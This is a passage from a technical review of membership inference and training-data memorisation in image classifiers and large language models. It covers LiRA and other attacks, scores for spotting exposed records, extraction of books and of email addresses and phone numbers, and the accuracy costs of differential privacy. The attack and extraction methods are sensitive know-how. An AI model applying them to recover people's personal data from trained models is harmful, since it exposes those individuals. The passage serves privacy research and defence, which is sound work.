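Typical records can be exposed too. LiRA caught 5% of the average pictures, and exposure is widespread when the dataset is small enough. Hu and colleagues' balanced version of CIFAR-100 had only about 63 training pictures per class, and its models classified about 39% of new pictures correctly. LiRA caught roughly 57% of members at a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, although no class was rarer than any other. A model with so little training data has to memorise much of what would be typical in a larger dataset.

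### Different attacks find different records

All these findings depend on the choice of attack. Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10, again with six runs of each and a false-positive rate of 10%. They measured the agreement between two lists of caught members with the Jaccard index, the number of records on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 records with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33.

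Even two runs of the same attack had little overlap in their results. Their average index was below 0.4 for every attack except the one that uses only loss, which involves no randomness. Most of the variation came from how the attacker randomly divided the data used to train the reference models.

Different attacks agreed even less. When the researchers counted every member that an attack caught in any of its six runs, the index between attacks was still generally below 0.4. It was generally below 0.1 when they counted only members caught in all six runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, half the pairs of attacks had an index below 0.004 on this stricter count, and the highest was 0.08.

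The attacks disagree partly because they measure different things. LiRA, for example, adjusts for each record's difficulty, while an attack based on loss alone does not (section 5). Wang and colleagues combined four attacks on a model trained on Texas hospital records and identified up to 16.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 7.8% for a single run of LiRA.

But weak attacks exaggerate the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' LiRA used 20 reference models and identified only 0.5% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Pollock and colleagues' version used 256 and identified 9.7%. An attack that identifies few members will agree poorly with any other, since it flags many of its records by chance. Wang and colleagues found that adding reference models improved agreement only slightly, so weak attacks may not explain all of the disagreement.

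The Jaccard index also falls when one attack is stronger than another. If a weaker attack catches half of the members that a stronger one catches and no others, the index is 0.5, although the two attacks don't conflict. This looks more like what Pollock and colleagues found when they compared LiRA with RMIA and a third attack that also uses reference models. LiRA caught about 93% of the members that at least one of the three caught.

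Pollock and colleagues also retrained the target model up to ten times with different random seeds. From their figures, about 1,070 pictures were caught every time, compared with 2,435 for a single model. So a sizeable group of pictures is consistently exposed, while the exposure of others depends on chance events in training. Agreement was also high on Wang and colleagues' mislabelled pictures, where LiRA and the attack that subtracts one reference model's loss had an index of 0.97.

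A developer can use a strong attack to identify the most exposed records fairly reliably, but a record that one weak attack misses may still be exposed.

### Predicting exposure from the training history

Pollock and colleagues found a way to rank records without any reference models, using information that the developer can collect while training the model once. It has three steps:

1. After each epoch, write down the model's loss on every training record.
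2. At the end, take each record's list of losses and find the value that a quarter of them fall below (the lower quartile) and the value that three-quarters fall below (the upper quartile).
3. Subtract the lower quartile from the upper one. The larger the difference, the more exposed the record is likely to be.

They call this the loss trace interquartile range, or LT-IQR. These invented figures show how it works:

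| | Lower quartile of loss | Upper quartile of loss | LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bee, learned almost at once | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Odd bee, learned late | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Picture that the model never learns | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

If the model ends up fitting both of the first two pictures, we can tell them apart by their losses over the course of training, but not by their final losses. Late learning is also a good guide to label memorisation, as section 2 described.

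Pollock and colleagues checked the LT-IQR ranking against the CIFAR-10 pictures that LiRA caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA had caught 92% of the 250 pictures with the highest LT-IQR, but only about 20% when the 250 were chosen by their final loss or by how strongly each one affected the model's weights. For the top 1% by LT-IQR, the share caught was 97% on CIFAR-100 and 94% on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

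The method is much better at finding some exposed pictures than at finding all of them:

| Share of CIFAR-10 training pictures selected | Selected pictures that LiRA caught | Share of all caught pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 9% |
| 5% | 76% | 39% |
| 10% | 60% | 61% |
| 20% | 42% | 86% |

In the last row, the attack missed over half of the pictures in the top fifth by LT-IQR, and about 340 exposed pictures were outside that fifth.

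Collecting the losses added at most about 20% to the training time. An RMIA attack with two reference models was 96% accurate in its top 1%, but required two more training runs. A record's average loss over all epochs worked about as well as LT-IQR, so the exact formula matters little.

The method's main weakness is that it ranks records without setting a threshold, so a developer cannot tell from a score of 1.4 whether a record is exposed. Scores also cannot be compared between models. One CIFAR-10 network had a lower average LT-IQR than another (0.37 against 0.64), but LiRA identified more of the first network's members (8.6% against 5.4%). LT-IQR also gives fairly high scores to some members that LiRA ranks as the least exposed. These may be members that LiRA misclassifies as non-members with high confidence.

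Accuracy also fell when the training method limited how much any one record could change the model. In the milder of two such tests, LiRA caught only 37% of the top 5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method also requires the losses from many epochs, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model or a developer who trains on each record just once.

### Predicting exposure from a finished model

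Dorseuil and colleagues designed a score that needs only the trained model and its training data. The last layer of most neural networks is a linear model applied to the network's internal representation of the input, so they adapted their analysis of linear regression to that layer. When there are two possible labels, the score simplifies to

score = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *h*/(1 − *h*)

where *p* is now the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The leverage *h* is now between 0 and 1, and measures how strongly the record's own label affects the model's prediction for it. It is high if few other records have a similar representation.

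If a model assigns 90% probability to the correct label of each of two training records, the records have the same loss, so a ranking by loss cannot separate them. But if one has a leverage of 0.02 and the other 0.5, their scores are 0.002 and 0.11, about a fiftyfold difference.

Here, a high loss counts as a sign of exposure, although attackers treat a low loss as a sign of membership. These uses are compatible because attackers have to infer whether a record was in the training data, while the developer already knows that it was. A loss that is still high after training suggests a difficult record, whose loss would probably have been even higher without training on it.

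To test the score, Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 reference models for each of eight combinations of dataset and model. They used LiRA to find the 1% of records that were most exposed on average across those models, then counted how many of these were in the top 5% when ranked by the score. A random ranking would put 5% of them there.

| Data | Model | Found by loss | Found by the new score |
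|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cell images | Pre-trained network, last layer retrained | 74% | 90% |
| California house prices | Neural network | 52% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small neural network | 54% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Larger neural network | 24% | 37% |
| Energy use of buildings | Neural network | 13% | 33% |
| Film reviews | Language model, all layers retrained | 28% | 29% |
| California house prices | Linear regression with a penalty on large weights | 12% | 13% |
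| Film reviews | Language model, last layer retrained | 11% | 8% |

The score worked best on the medical images, but on the film reviews it was hardly better than the loss. The result for energy use is very uncertain, because the most exposed 1% of that small dataset was about seven records. The researchers suspect that the language model with only its last layer retrained had learned very little, which would leave few exposed records to find.

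The score agrees poorly with LiRA for linear regression, even though the theory describes linear models best. This is probably because a linear model trained on thousands of houses with only a few features barely depends on any one house. LiRA's success rate on each house, measured over 200 models, has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so which houses fall in its "most exposed" 1% may be largely a matter of chance. The low agreement is therefore only weak evidence against the score.

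A more serious concern is that the score uses only the last layer, so it may miss records that earlier layers have memorised (section 4). But when Dorseuil and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to the whole network, it was slower and found fewer of the exposed records. Another limitation is that the last-layer score finds fewer of the records most exposed to RMIA or to Shokri and colleagues' attack, particularly when the model predicts numbers instead of classes.

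Scoring a whole dataset was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training LiRA's reference models. LT-IQR and Dorseuil and colleagues' score are both most useful for choosing which records to test with a stronger attack. Neither can show that the remaining records are safe. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% by LT-IQR left out 61% of the pictures that LiRA caught, and the top 5% by Dorseuil and colleagues' score left out 37% of the most exposed 1%. These percentages cannot be compared directly, because Pollock and colleagues tested LT-IQR on records caught in one particular model, while Dorseuil and colleagues looked for records exposed on average over many models.

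## Single texts in large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained many times over on the same tens of thousands of pictures. Developers usually train large language models on billions or trillions of words and use most of them only once, so a single text has far less influence on the model.

Much of the training text for language models also exists in many near-copies, which makes the distinction between members and non-members less clear (section 6). A text has no single label, because the model makes a separate prediction for every token. Reference models are also a problem, since each one can take as much compute to train as the target model.

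In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training passes over a huge dataset and the unclear boundary between members and non-members. But they had no suitable reference models, so the attacks may have been too weak.

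### A strong attack on one-pass training

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The training texts were web pages from C4, averaging about 400 tokens. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about 64 had trained on any given text. They then used LiRA, with a model's average loss on the text as the score.

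In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once. It had 20 training tokens per weight, following a common rule for making good use of a computing budget.

| Weights | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
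| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The attack always beat random guessing, so one training pass leaves a detectable trace. But the AUC never reached 0.7, and adding more reference models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. A better score might help more, but basing the attack on the model's raw outputs (logits) instead of the loss lowered the AUC for the 140-million-weight model from 0.678 to 0.576.

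Hayes and colleagues had expected exposure to stay about the same, because data and model size grew together. They have no firm explanation for the uneven results, though training settings may be partly responsible. In another experiment, the 140-million-weight model had an AUC of only 0.573 after its first pass. They attribute this low score to a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training).

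The pattern was clearer when every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts. Averaged over 16 repetitions, exposure then rose steadily with model size. A larger model trained on proportionally more data may therefore be no more exposed than a smaller one.

### Repeated passes and fine-tuning

Exposure rises quickly when a model sees the same texts again. Hayes and colleagues trained the 44-million-weight model with two passes over half its usual data, keeping the total amount of training the same, and the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For the 140-million-weight model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes over 7 million texts. When that model was trained on only 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13.

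So language models can be as exposed as image classifiers if they train repeatedly on little data. This is common in fine-tuning, where a developer continues to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a hospital's notes. Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles (AG News) and on texts containing invented personal details (ai4privacy), then ran their InfoRMIA attack with a single reference model:

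| Fine-tuning data | Passes | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 0.843 | 23.0% |
| AG News | 4 | 0.945 | 16.2% |
| ai4privacy | 1 | 0.644 | 10.6% |
| ai4privacy | 4 | 0.822 | 27.2% |

Three more training passes on AG News raised the AUC but lowered the share of members identified at the strict threshold. Hayes and colleagues also found that extra passes did not improve the attack at very low false-positive rates. More training makes texts easier to detect on average, but it may not help an attacker who can tolerate only a few false positives.

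Newer attacks on fine-tuned models need less preparation. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models themselves, so they knew which texts were members, and trained a classifier to recognise members from token-by-token statistics. The classifier also worked on types of network it had not been trained on, and it reached an AUC of 0.865 on computer code despite being trained only on ordinary prose.

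Ilić and colleagues conclude that this leakage is intrinsic to training with the usual next-token prediction loss. But Hayes and colleagues trained their models with the same loss, and those models leaked little after one pass over the training data, so the amount of repetition matters a lot.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the tokens a model predicts wrongly are much more useful to an attacker than those it predicts correctly. One likely reason is that a model often gives an easy token a high probability even if it never trained on the text, so training on it can raise that probability only slightly.

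### Which texts are most exposed

Hayes and colleagues also examined individual texts, using the 140-million-weight model after one pass. Texts used late in training tended to be more exposed than those used early. Training on 7 million texts in batches of 128 changes the model's weights about 55,000 times, and later changes can erase the effect of an early text. A text's exposure therefore depends partly on its place in the training order, which is unrelated to its content.

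The most exposed texts also tended to be longer and contain more unusual words and more characters that the model's vocabulary did not cover. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (2024) found that attacks work better on long texts and on texts that differ more from one another.

A simple calculation shows why length helps. Suppose training on a text lowers the loss on each token by 0.02 on average, and each token's loss varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the tokens vary independently, the two LiRA curves for a text of *L* tokens are

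*d* = 0.02 × √*L* / 0.2

standard deviations apart. That is 1 for 100 tokens and 2 for 400, which would raise the share of members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 1.8% to 14% (section 5). In practice, the losses on different tokens vary together, so the benefit is smaller.

The link with unusual words fits the long-tail theory, but there was little sign that any texts were exposed as reliably as the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, only 713 were. Half the candidates were members, so random guessing would have found about 500. If only a tenth had been members, about 22% of the texts picked this way would have been members. Some of the errors may come from the bell curves, which are least reliable for extreme scores.

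The attack's decisions about single texts were also unstable. In a separate test on 16.8 million texts, Hayes and colleagues converted each likelihood ratio to a probability of membership, so that a ratio of 1 became 50%. Members averaged a probability of 54.3%, but a member's probability varied between target models with a typical standard deviation of 14.3 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, LiRA would correctly identify a typical member only about 62% of the time. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the final version of the study, concludes that many of the decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

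Removing duplicates from C4 lowered the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680. But this was a weak test, because deduplication removed only about 4% of the texts and left many looser variants.

### Evidence from larger models

Hayes and colleagues' largest model had about a billion weights, and their results on order, length and extraction come from a model with 140 million. Leading language models are far larger, and training 128 reference models of that size would be too expensive. Studies of larger models therefore rely on weaker comparisons.

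*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used two model families with public training data, OLMo-2 and Pythia. An index gave the exact number of times a sentence appeared in each family's data. The test sentences came from the middle of six classic novels, and most of the non-members were copies with one word changed.

An attack based on loss alone had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, so more copies did not make a sentence easier to detect. These modest scores may not reflect memorisation, because the model usually gave the original sentence a lower loss than the altered one by about the same amount whether the original had one copy or a hundred. The original word probably fitted the sentence better than its replacement. The AUC was 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies.

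Nik Khah then compared the two families' losses on the same sentence, which removes most of the effect of the sentence's difficulty. If copies matter, the family with more copies should have the lower loss. Among sentences from the same book, the correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion weights and −0.07 for those with 12 to 13 billion. Both correlations are in the expected direction, but each explains less than 1% of the variation, and the result for the larger models could be due to chance.

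The sentences were short, and the novels exist in many editions with different punctuation and line breaks. A sentence with one exact copy may therefore have had many near-copies in the training data. The experiment suggests that an extra copy of a well-known text makes little difference, but it cannot rule out high exposure for a long text that appears nowhere else.

### Detecting a text and reciting it

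A membership attack can detect a text even if the model will almost never recite it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Of these texts, 713 were members, and the probability for the most extractable member was about 1 in 100,000. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing that passage.

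Membership attacks depend on how much training on a text changes the model's output, while recitation depends on how probable the text is afterwards. Suppose training lowers the average loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.8. The probability of producing the whole passage is e^(−50 × loss), so it rises from e^(−150) to e^(−140), about 22,000-fold. An attacker with good reference models may be able to detect that change, but e^(−140) is only about 10^(−61), so the model will never produce the passage in practice.

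Conversely, a model can recite a famous quotation even though it is hard to tell whether any particular page containing it was in the training data (section 2).

Hayes and colleagues report no correlation between how detectable a training text is and whether the model recites it. Their test covered only the most detectable texts in a small model after one pass over the training data, so it supports a narrower conclusion. Larger models recite more, and a rare text that a model has learned thoroughly could be both easy to detect and likely to be recited.

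Cooper and colleagues found a similar gap between memorising and reciting in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model with 70 billion weights. They calculated the probability of each 50-token passage in a book given the 50 tokens before it. For comparison, they used a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended, and removed its quotations from older works. A passage counted as memorised if it was more probable than every remaining passage in the newer book.

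By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that an attacker could extract word for word, with 95% probability, in 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. The model had also memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* but practically none of *Killer Instinct*, so memorisation varies widely even among published novels. The test does not show whether a particular copy of a book was in the training data, since bestsellers and quotations from them are widespread online.

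A model that cannot reproduce a passage exactly may still come close. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri tested Pythia-6.9B on the last ten tokens of each of 7,000 training texts, giving it the correct text up to each token. The correct token was the model's top prediction all ten times for 10.5% of the texts, and eight or nine times for another 18.7%. They recovered some of these near-misses by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model. However, ten tokens are too few to prove memorisation, as Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test showed (section 2), and many of the easiest passages were computer code, which is often predictable.

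### Rare personal details

Averages over whole texts can hide the leak of a single phone number. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from Pythia's training data, each with a real email address or phone number, and for each had Pythia-6.9B generate 32 continuations of the text just before that detail. The model produced the exact detail for 83 documents (16.6%), excluding cases where it also did so after unrelated text. The rate was 36% for code and similar files and 12% for prose. The overall rate was lower in smaller models, falling to 5.6% at 410 million weights.

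On a different set of documents, Maricato tested whether text generated by a model could reveal membership. A simple classifier using only the documents' words had an AUC of 0.646, because members and non-members differed slightly in wording. Adding information from the model's continuations raised the AUC by 0.009, which could be due to chance.

Maricato attributes each leaked detail to a particular document, but the control does not establish that the model learned it there. A programmer's email address may appear in hundreds of files, and a model might guess a work address from a name and an employer. Only a model trained without the document could show whether that document was responsible. This matters to anyone deciding what to delete, though perhaps not to the person whose address the model reveals.

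Tao and Shokri looked for leaks within a text by applying InfoRMIA to each token separately. They treated each token as the label for the text before it and used the other tokens in the vocabulary as the comparison records. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 10-token phone number by 3 but leaves the rest of the 200-token letter containing it unchanged. The average rise across the letter is 0.15, so a harmless letter with a rise of 0.3 on every token would rank higher, although training had a much greater effect on the phone number.

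Their fine-tuned GPT-2 models showed the same problem. On ai4privacy, where personal details are labelled, a text's overall score was only weakly related to the scores of its private tokens. Two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no private details. Private tokens scored slightly lower on average than other tokens, so a successful attack on a text does not show that the model has memorised anything sensitive in it.

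On AG News, by contrast, names of people and artworks had the highest average scores. These models are tiny by current standards, and the findings concern fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence of which details a large model retains from a single pass over its training data.

### Separating memorised text from common phrases

A model may reproduce a name from its training data simply because the name is common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, designed a test for this that needs no retraining. It splits a training text into an opening *p* and an ending *s*, and counts the text as memorised if

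P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model continues the opening with that ending. P(*s*) is the probability of the same ending averaged over 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. The first condition requires that the model could plausibly produce the ending, and *m* is 1% for four-token endings and 0.01% for 50-token ones. The second requires the ending to be specific to this opening. The researchers set *n* separately for each model, using endings known to be easy to predict.

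Suppose a model gives each of two endings a 6% probability after its own opening. One ending, "United States of America", averages 2% after random openings, so its own opening makes it 3 times as likely. The other, the name of an obscure club, averages 0.002%, so its own opening makes it 3,000 times as likely, which is much better evidence of memorisation.

In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, with 13 billion weights, between 55% and 90% of the texts that met the first condition failed the second. Failure rates were highest for four-token names, many of them belonging to politicians, celebrities and countries. Even among 50-token passages that each appeared only once in the Pile, about 40% failed the second condition.

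Tiwari and colleagues checked the metric against counterfactual memorisation for 50 texts, retraining a small GPT-2 model (124 million weights) without each one. The correlation was 0.71, so the metric is a useful but rough substitute, at least in a model of that size.

The metric can filter out common phrases, but a high ratio does not prove that the model memorised the text. A model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" without having trained on that text, yet the ratio is high because the ending is improbable after a random opening. A high ratio also does not show that an attacker could detect the text's membership, which still depends on how the model would have behaved if it had not trained on the text.

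## What it costs to protect the exposed records

Deleting the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place (section 6). To protect every record, a developer has to limit how much the model can depend on any one of them. The standard method is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing a single record hardly changes what the training algorithm produces.

### The cap on every attack

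A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *E* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) is in *E*] + δ

Either dataset can be the one with the extra record. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ allows for rare failures, and researchers set it very low, such as 0.00001 for a dataset of 50,000 records.

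The limit on membership attacks follows directly. Let *D* contain the target record and *D′* lack it, and let *E* be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The two probabilities are then the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates on that record, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for every record and every attack, even if the attacker knows all the other training records. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. Together, with δ close to 0, they allow at most the following:

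| ε | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

If a tenth of the candidates are members, at most 23% of an attacker's membership claims can be correct at ε = 1, however selective the attacker is. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee barely limits how often the attacker can be right.

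In practice, private training usually protects records better than its ε suggests, because it adds bell-curve noise, which restricts the attacker more than these two limits do. For a single noisy release with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the attacker must distinguish between two bell curves about 1.7 standard deviations apart. By the formula in section 5, the best attack would identify about 8% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

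### How private training works

Most developers who want this guarantee use differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training in two ways, at steps 3 and 4:

1. Pick a random batch of training records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each of the model's weights would change the loss on that record.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
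4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Adjust the weights accordingly and start again with a new batch.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the weights in a single step, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Each step adds to the total ε, so longer training requires either more noise per step or a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Why the cap costs accuracy

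A record's label memorisation equals the advantage of a simple membership attack (section 5), so limiting the advantage of attacks also limits memorisation. Feldman used this to calculate the minimum accuracy a model must lose to protect privacy.

In section 3's example with ten equally likely labels, a model trained without a given singleton labels it correctly 10% of the time. Under differential privacy, including the singleton in training can raise this to at most e^ε × 10% (ignoring δ), which is 27% at ε = 1. The same limit applies if the algorithm protects only the labels. By the theorem in section 3, every singleton that a model mislabels adds to the model's expected error on new data.

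Subpopulations with a few examples lose less accuracy than those with only one. The privacy guarantee for two examples together is 2ε, so at ε = 1 the model can label them correctly up to 74% of the time.

Feldman's worked example has ten classes, subpopulations that follow a Zipf distribution, and a learner whose memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5. That learner labels at most 60% of singletons correctly. Differential privacy with ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) gives the same limit.

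| Subpopulations | Training records | Lowest achievable error | Minimum extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

At ε = 1, the same calculation gives a minimum extra error of 2.7, 6.4 and 5.6 points.

The rows can also describe groups within one dataset. Suppose 50,000 records come from a majority and 10,000 from a minority that is just as varied, and that data from one group don't help the model with the other. The majority then loses 1.5 points and the minority 3.5, because more of the minority's subpopulations have only a single record. A group can also lose more because it is more varied. If two groups have 50,000 records each, but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other 5,000, the first loses about twice as much.

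At ε = 2.3, the limit of e^ε × 10% reaches 100%, but differential privacy still forces some errors because the definition also applies to wrong labels. Models trained with a singleton must mislabel it at least e^(−ε) × 90% of the time, which is about 9% at ε = 2.3, 1.6% at ε = 4 and 0.03% at ε = 8. The noise can cause many more errors than this minimum. At the noise level in the ε = 8 example above, a model could label at most about 65% of these singletons correctly.

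### Who loses accuracy in practice

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, provided the first evidence that private training harms some groups much more than others. In their clearest experiment, they cut the number of 8s in the MNIST digits from 5,851 to 500, then compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which were still common.

| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
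|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD (ε = 6.23) | 98% | 77% |

Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, but the two together lowered it much further. A batch of 256 pictures contained only two or three 8s, and because the model was bad at them, their gradients were long. Clipping shortened those gradients to about the length of the noise, so the model could barely learn from them. At the end of training, the gradients for the 8s still averaged 110 in length before clipping, compared with 11 for the common digits. Training for longer did not close the gap.

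Most of the 20-point drop probably comes from how DP-SGD works, not from the definition of privacy, so a better algorithm might avoid it. Feldman's theorem does not explain a loss this large, because differential privacy protects one record at a time, and a model can learn a great deal from 500 similar pictures even if no single one matters much. Larger batches narrowed the gap but also raised ε.

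Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in other tasks. With private training, a model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A model that sorted nature photographs into eight broad groups, such as birds and reptiles, did nearly as well on the large groups as it did with ordinary training, but much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, as the private model did well on them even though they were fairly rare. In a test on age groups, the classes with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training lost the most.

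Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions for simplified models. In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), the error caused by privacy protection shrinks as a group's share of the data grows, and experiments confirmed that records with rare features were misclassified most often. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) finds that noise harms rare data more than typical data, and that adding more atypical training records stops improving accuracy. Both papers rely on upper limits on error, and a higher limit for rare data suggests but does not prove a higher error.

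### The dilemma

Unusual records are the most exposed if left unprotected, but a model trained to protect them does worst on people like those they describe. If a hospital trains a model with this protection on a dataset containing one case of a rare disease, an attacker will struggle to tell whether that patient was included, but the model may also fail to recognise the disease in the next patient.

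Li and colleagues criticise privacy methods for discarding valid rare records along with errors. A private algorithm limits the influence of a mislabelled X-ray and a correctly labelled rare one in the same way.

The measures against overfitting in section 5 made attacks less successful without lowering accuracy, but they guarantee nothing to anyone.

### Public pre-training

A developer can first train a model on public data without privacy protection, then fine-tune it on the sensitive records with DP-SGD. The model then has less to memorise from the sensitive records (section 3).

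Pre-training can greatly reduce the error that differential privacy forces on singletons. Suppose the pre-trained model would label 90% of them correctly without training on them. At ε = 1, differential privacy then forces an error rate of about 4% on these records, compared with 73% for a learner that has to guess among ten labels.

In practice, pre-training has not removed the gap between groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face and nature models had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and the private versions still did worse on small groups. These models date from 2019, and a model with broader pre-training might do better.

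The guarantee covers only the records used for fine-tuning. It does not protect people whose photographs or writing were in the public data, even if they never agreed to that use.

### Measuring each record's own ε

The reported ε is a worst case because it assumes that a record's gradient is as long as clipping allows at every step. Most gradients are shorter, so *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate ε for each training record. The method regularly measures the length of every record's gradient during training, uses that length to calculate the privacy loss at each step, and adds up the losses.

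| Dataset | Lowest tenth of records | Median | Records at the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | up to 2.7 | 6.7 | about 35% |
| MNIST | up to 0.24 | 0.43 | about 3% |

On CIFAR-10, ε values for individual records ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. For a record with an ε of 2.7, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most about 1.5%. For the median record the limit is 84%, so the guarantee for a typical CIFAR-10 picture is better than the headline figure but still weak. On MNIST, an easier dataset, the median limit is 0.15%.

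Records with a high final loss tended to have a high ε, so the groups with the lowest accuracy also had the weakest protection. The average ε for cats, the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. In a face dataset, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35.1% higher than the group with the highest, although that model had been pre-trained on ImageNet.

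A developer can safely tell each person their own ε, because it is calculated from only that person's record and the sequence of models from private training. Publishing everyone's values would be risky, since a high ε reveals that a record is unusual. Yu and colleagues showed that a developer can release averages and medians with very little extra privacy loss.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that this calculation treats the intermediate models as fixed, although they vary randomly between training runs. Their method averages each step's privacy loss over repeated runs. The guarantee applies to one record in one particular dataset, and for some records the resulting ε was less than a tenth of the headline value. Records that the model classified correctly generally had better guarantees than those it got wrong. In practice the averages are estimates, and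 in one experiment the researchers based them on ten training runs.

Thudi and colleagues' results help explain why membership attacks fail on so many records. If the model has already learned from similar records, a record's gradient becomes small and including it makes little difference. A strong per-record guarantee also means that the model cannot have memorised the record. Unlike the headline ε, however, this guarantee depends on the rest of the dataset, so it may no longer hold if someone deletes the similar records.

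These calculations show that typical records are safer than the headline ε implies, but they do not change the model, so the worst-case records are no better protected.

### Using up each record's budget

*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) uses individual accounting to improve accuracy. Every record starts with the same privacy budget. Each training step uses up an amount proportional to the square of the record's clipped gradient length, and a record drops out of training when its budget runs out. A record whose gradients are always half the maximum length uses a quarter as much budget per step as a record at the maximum, so it can take part in four times as many steps.

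Everyone gets the same guarantee, the headline ε. Feldman and Zrnic stress that a figure for an individual record is not a formal guarantee by itself, because it depends on the record's sensitive contents.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the method raised accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6% when the training settings were already well tuned, and from 84.5% to 92.3% when the clipping limit was too high. At ε = 1 with good settings, it made no difference. The method therefore helps mainly when developers cannot tune their settings carefully.

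Feldman and Zrnic's method may not help rare groups. Records with large gradients, which tend to be the hard ones, use up their privacy budgets first, so the extra steps train mostly on easy records. Their paper reports only overall accuracy, which could rise even if accuracy on rare groups fell.

### Choosing different guarantees for different people

A developer can also set each record's ε in advance, and could base it on how much privacy each person asked for. *Have it your way* (2023) implements this in DP-SGD by using some records less often or clipping their gradients to a shorter length.

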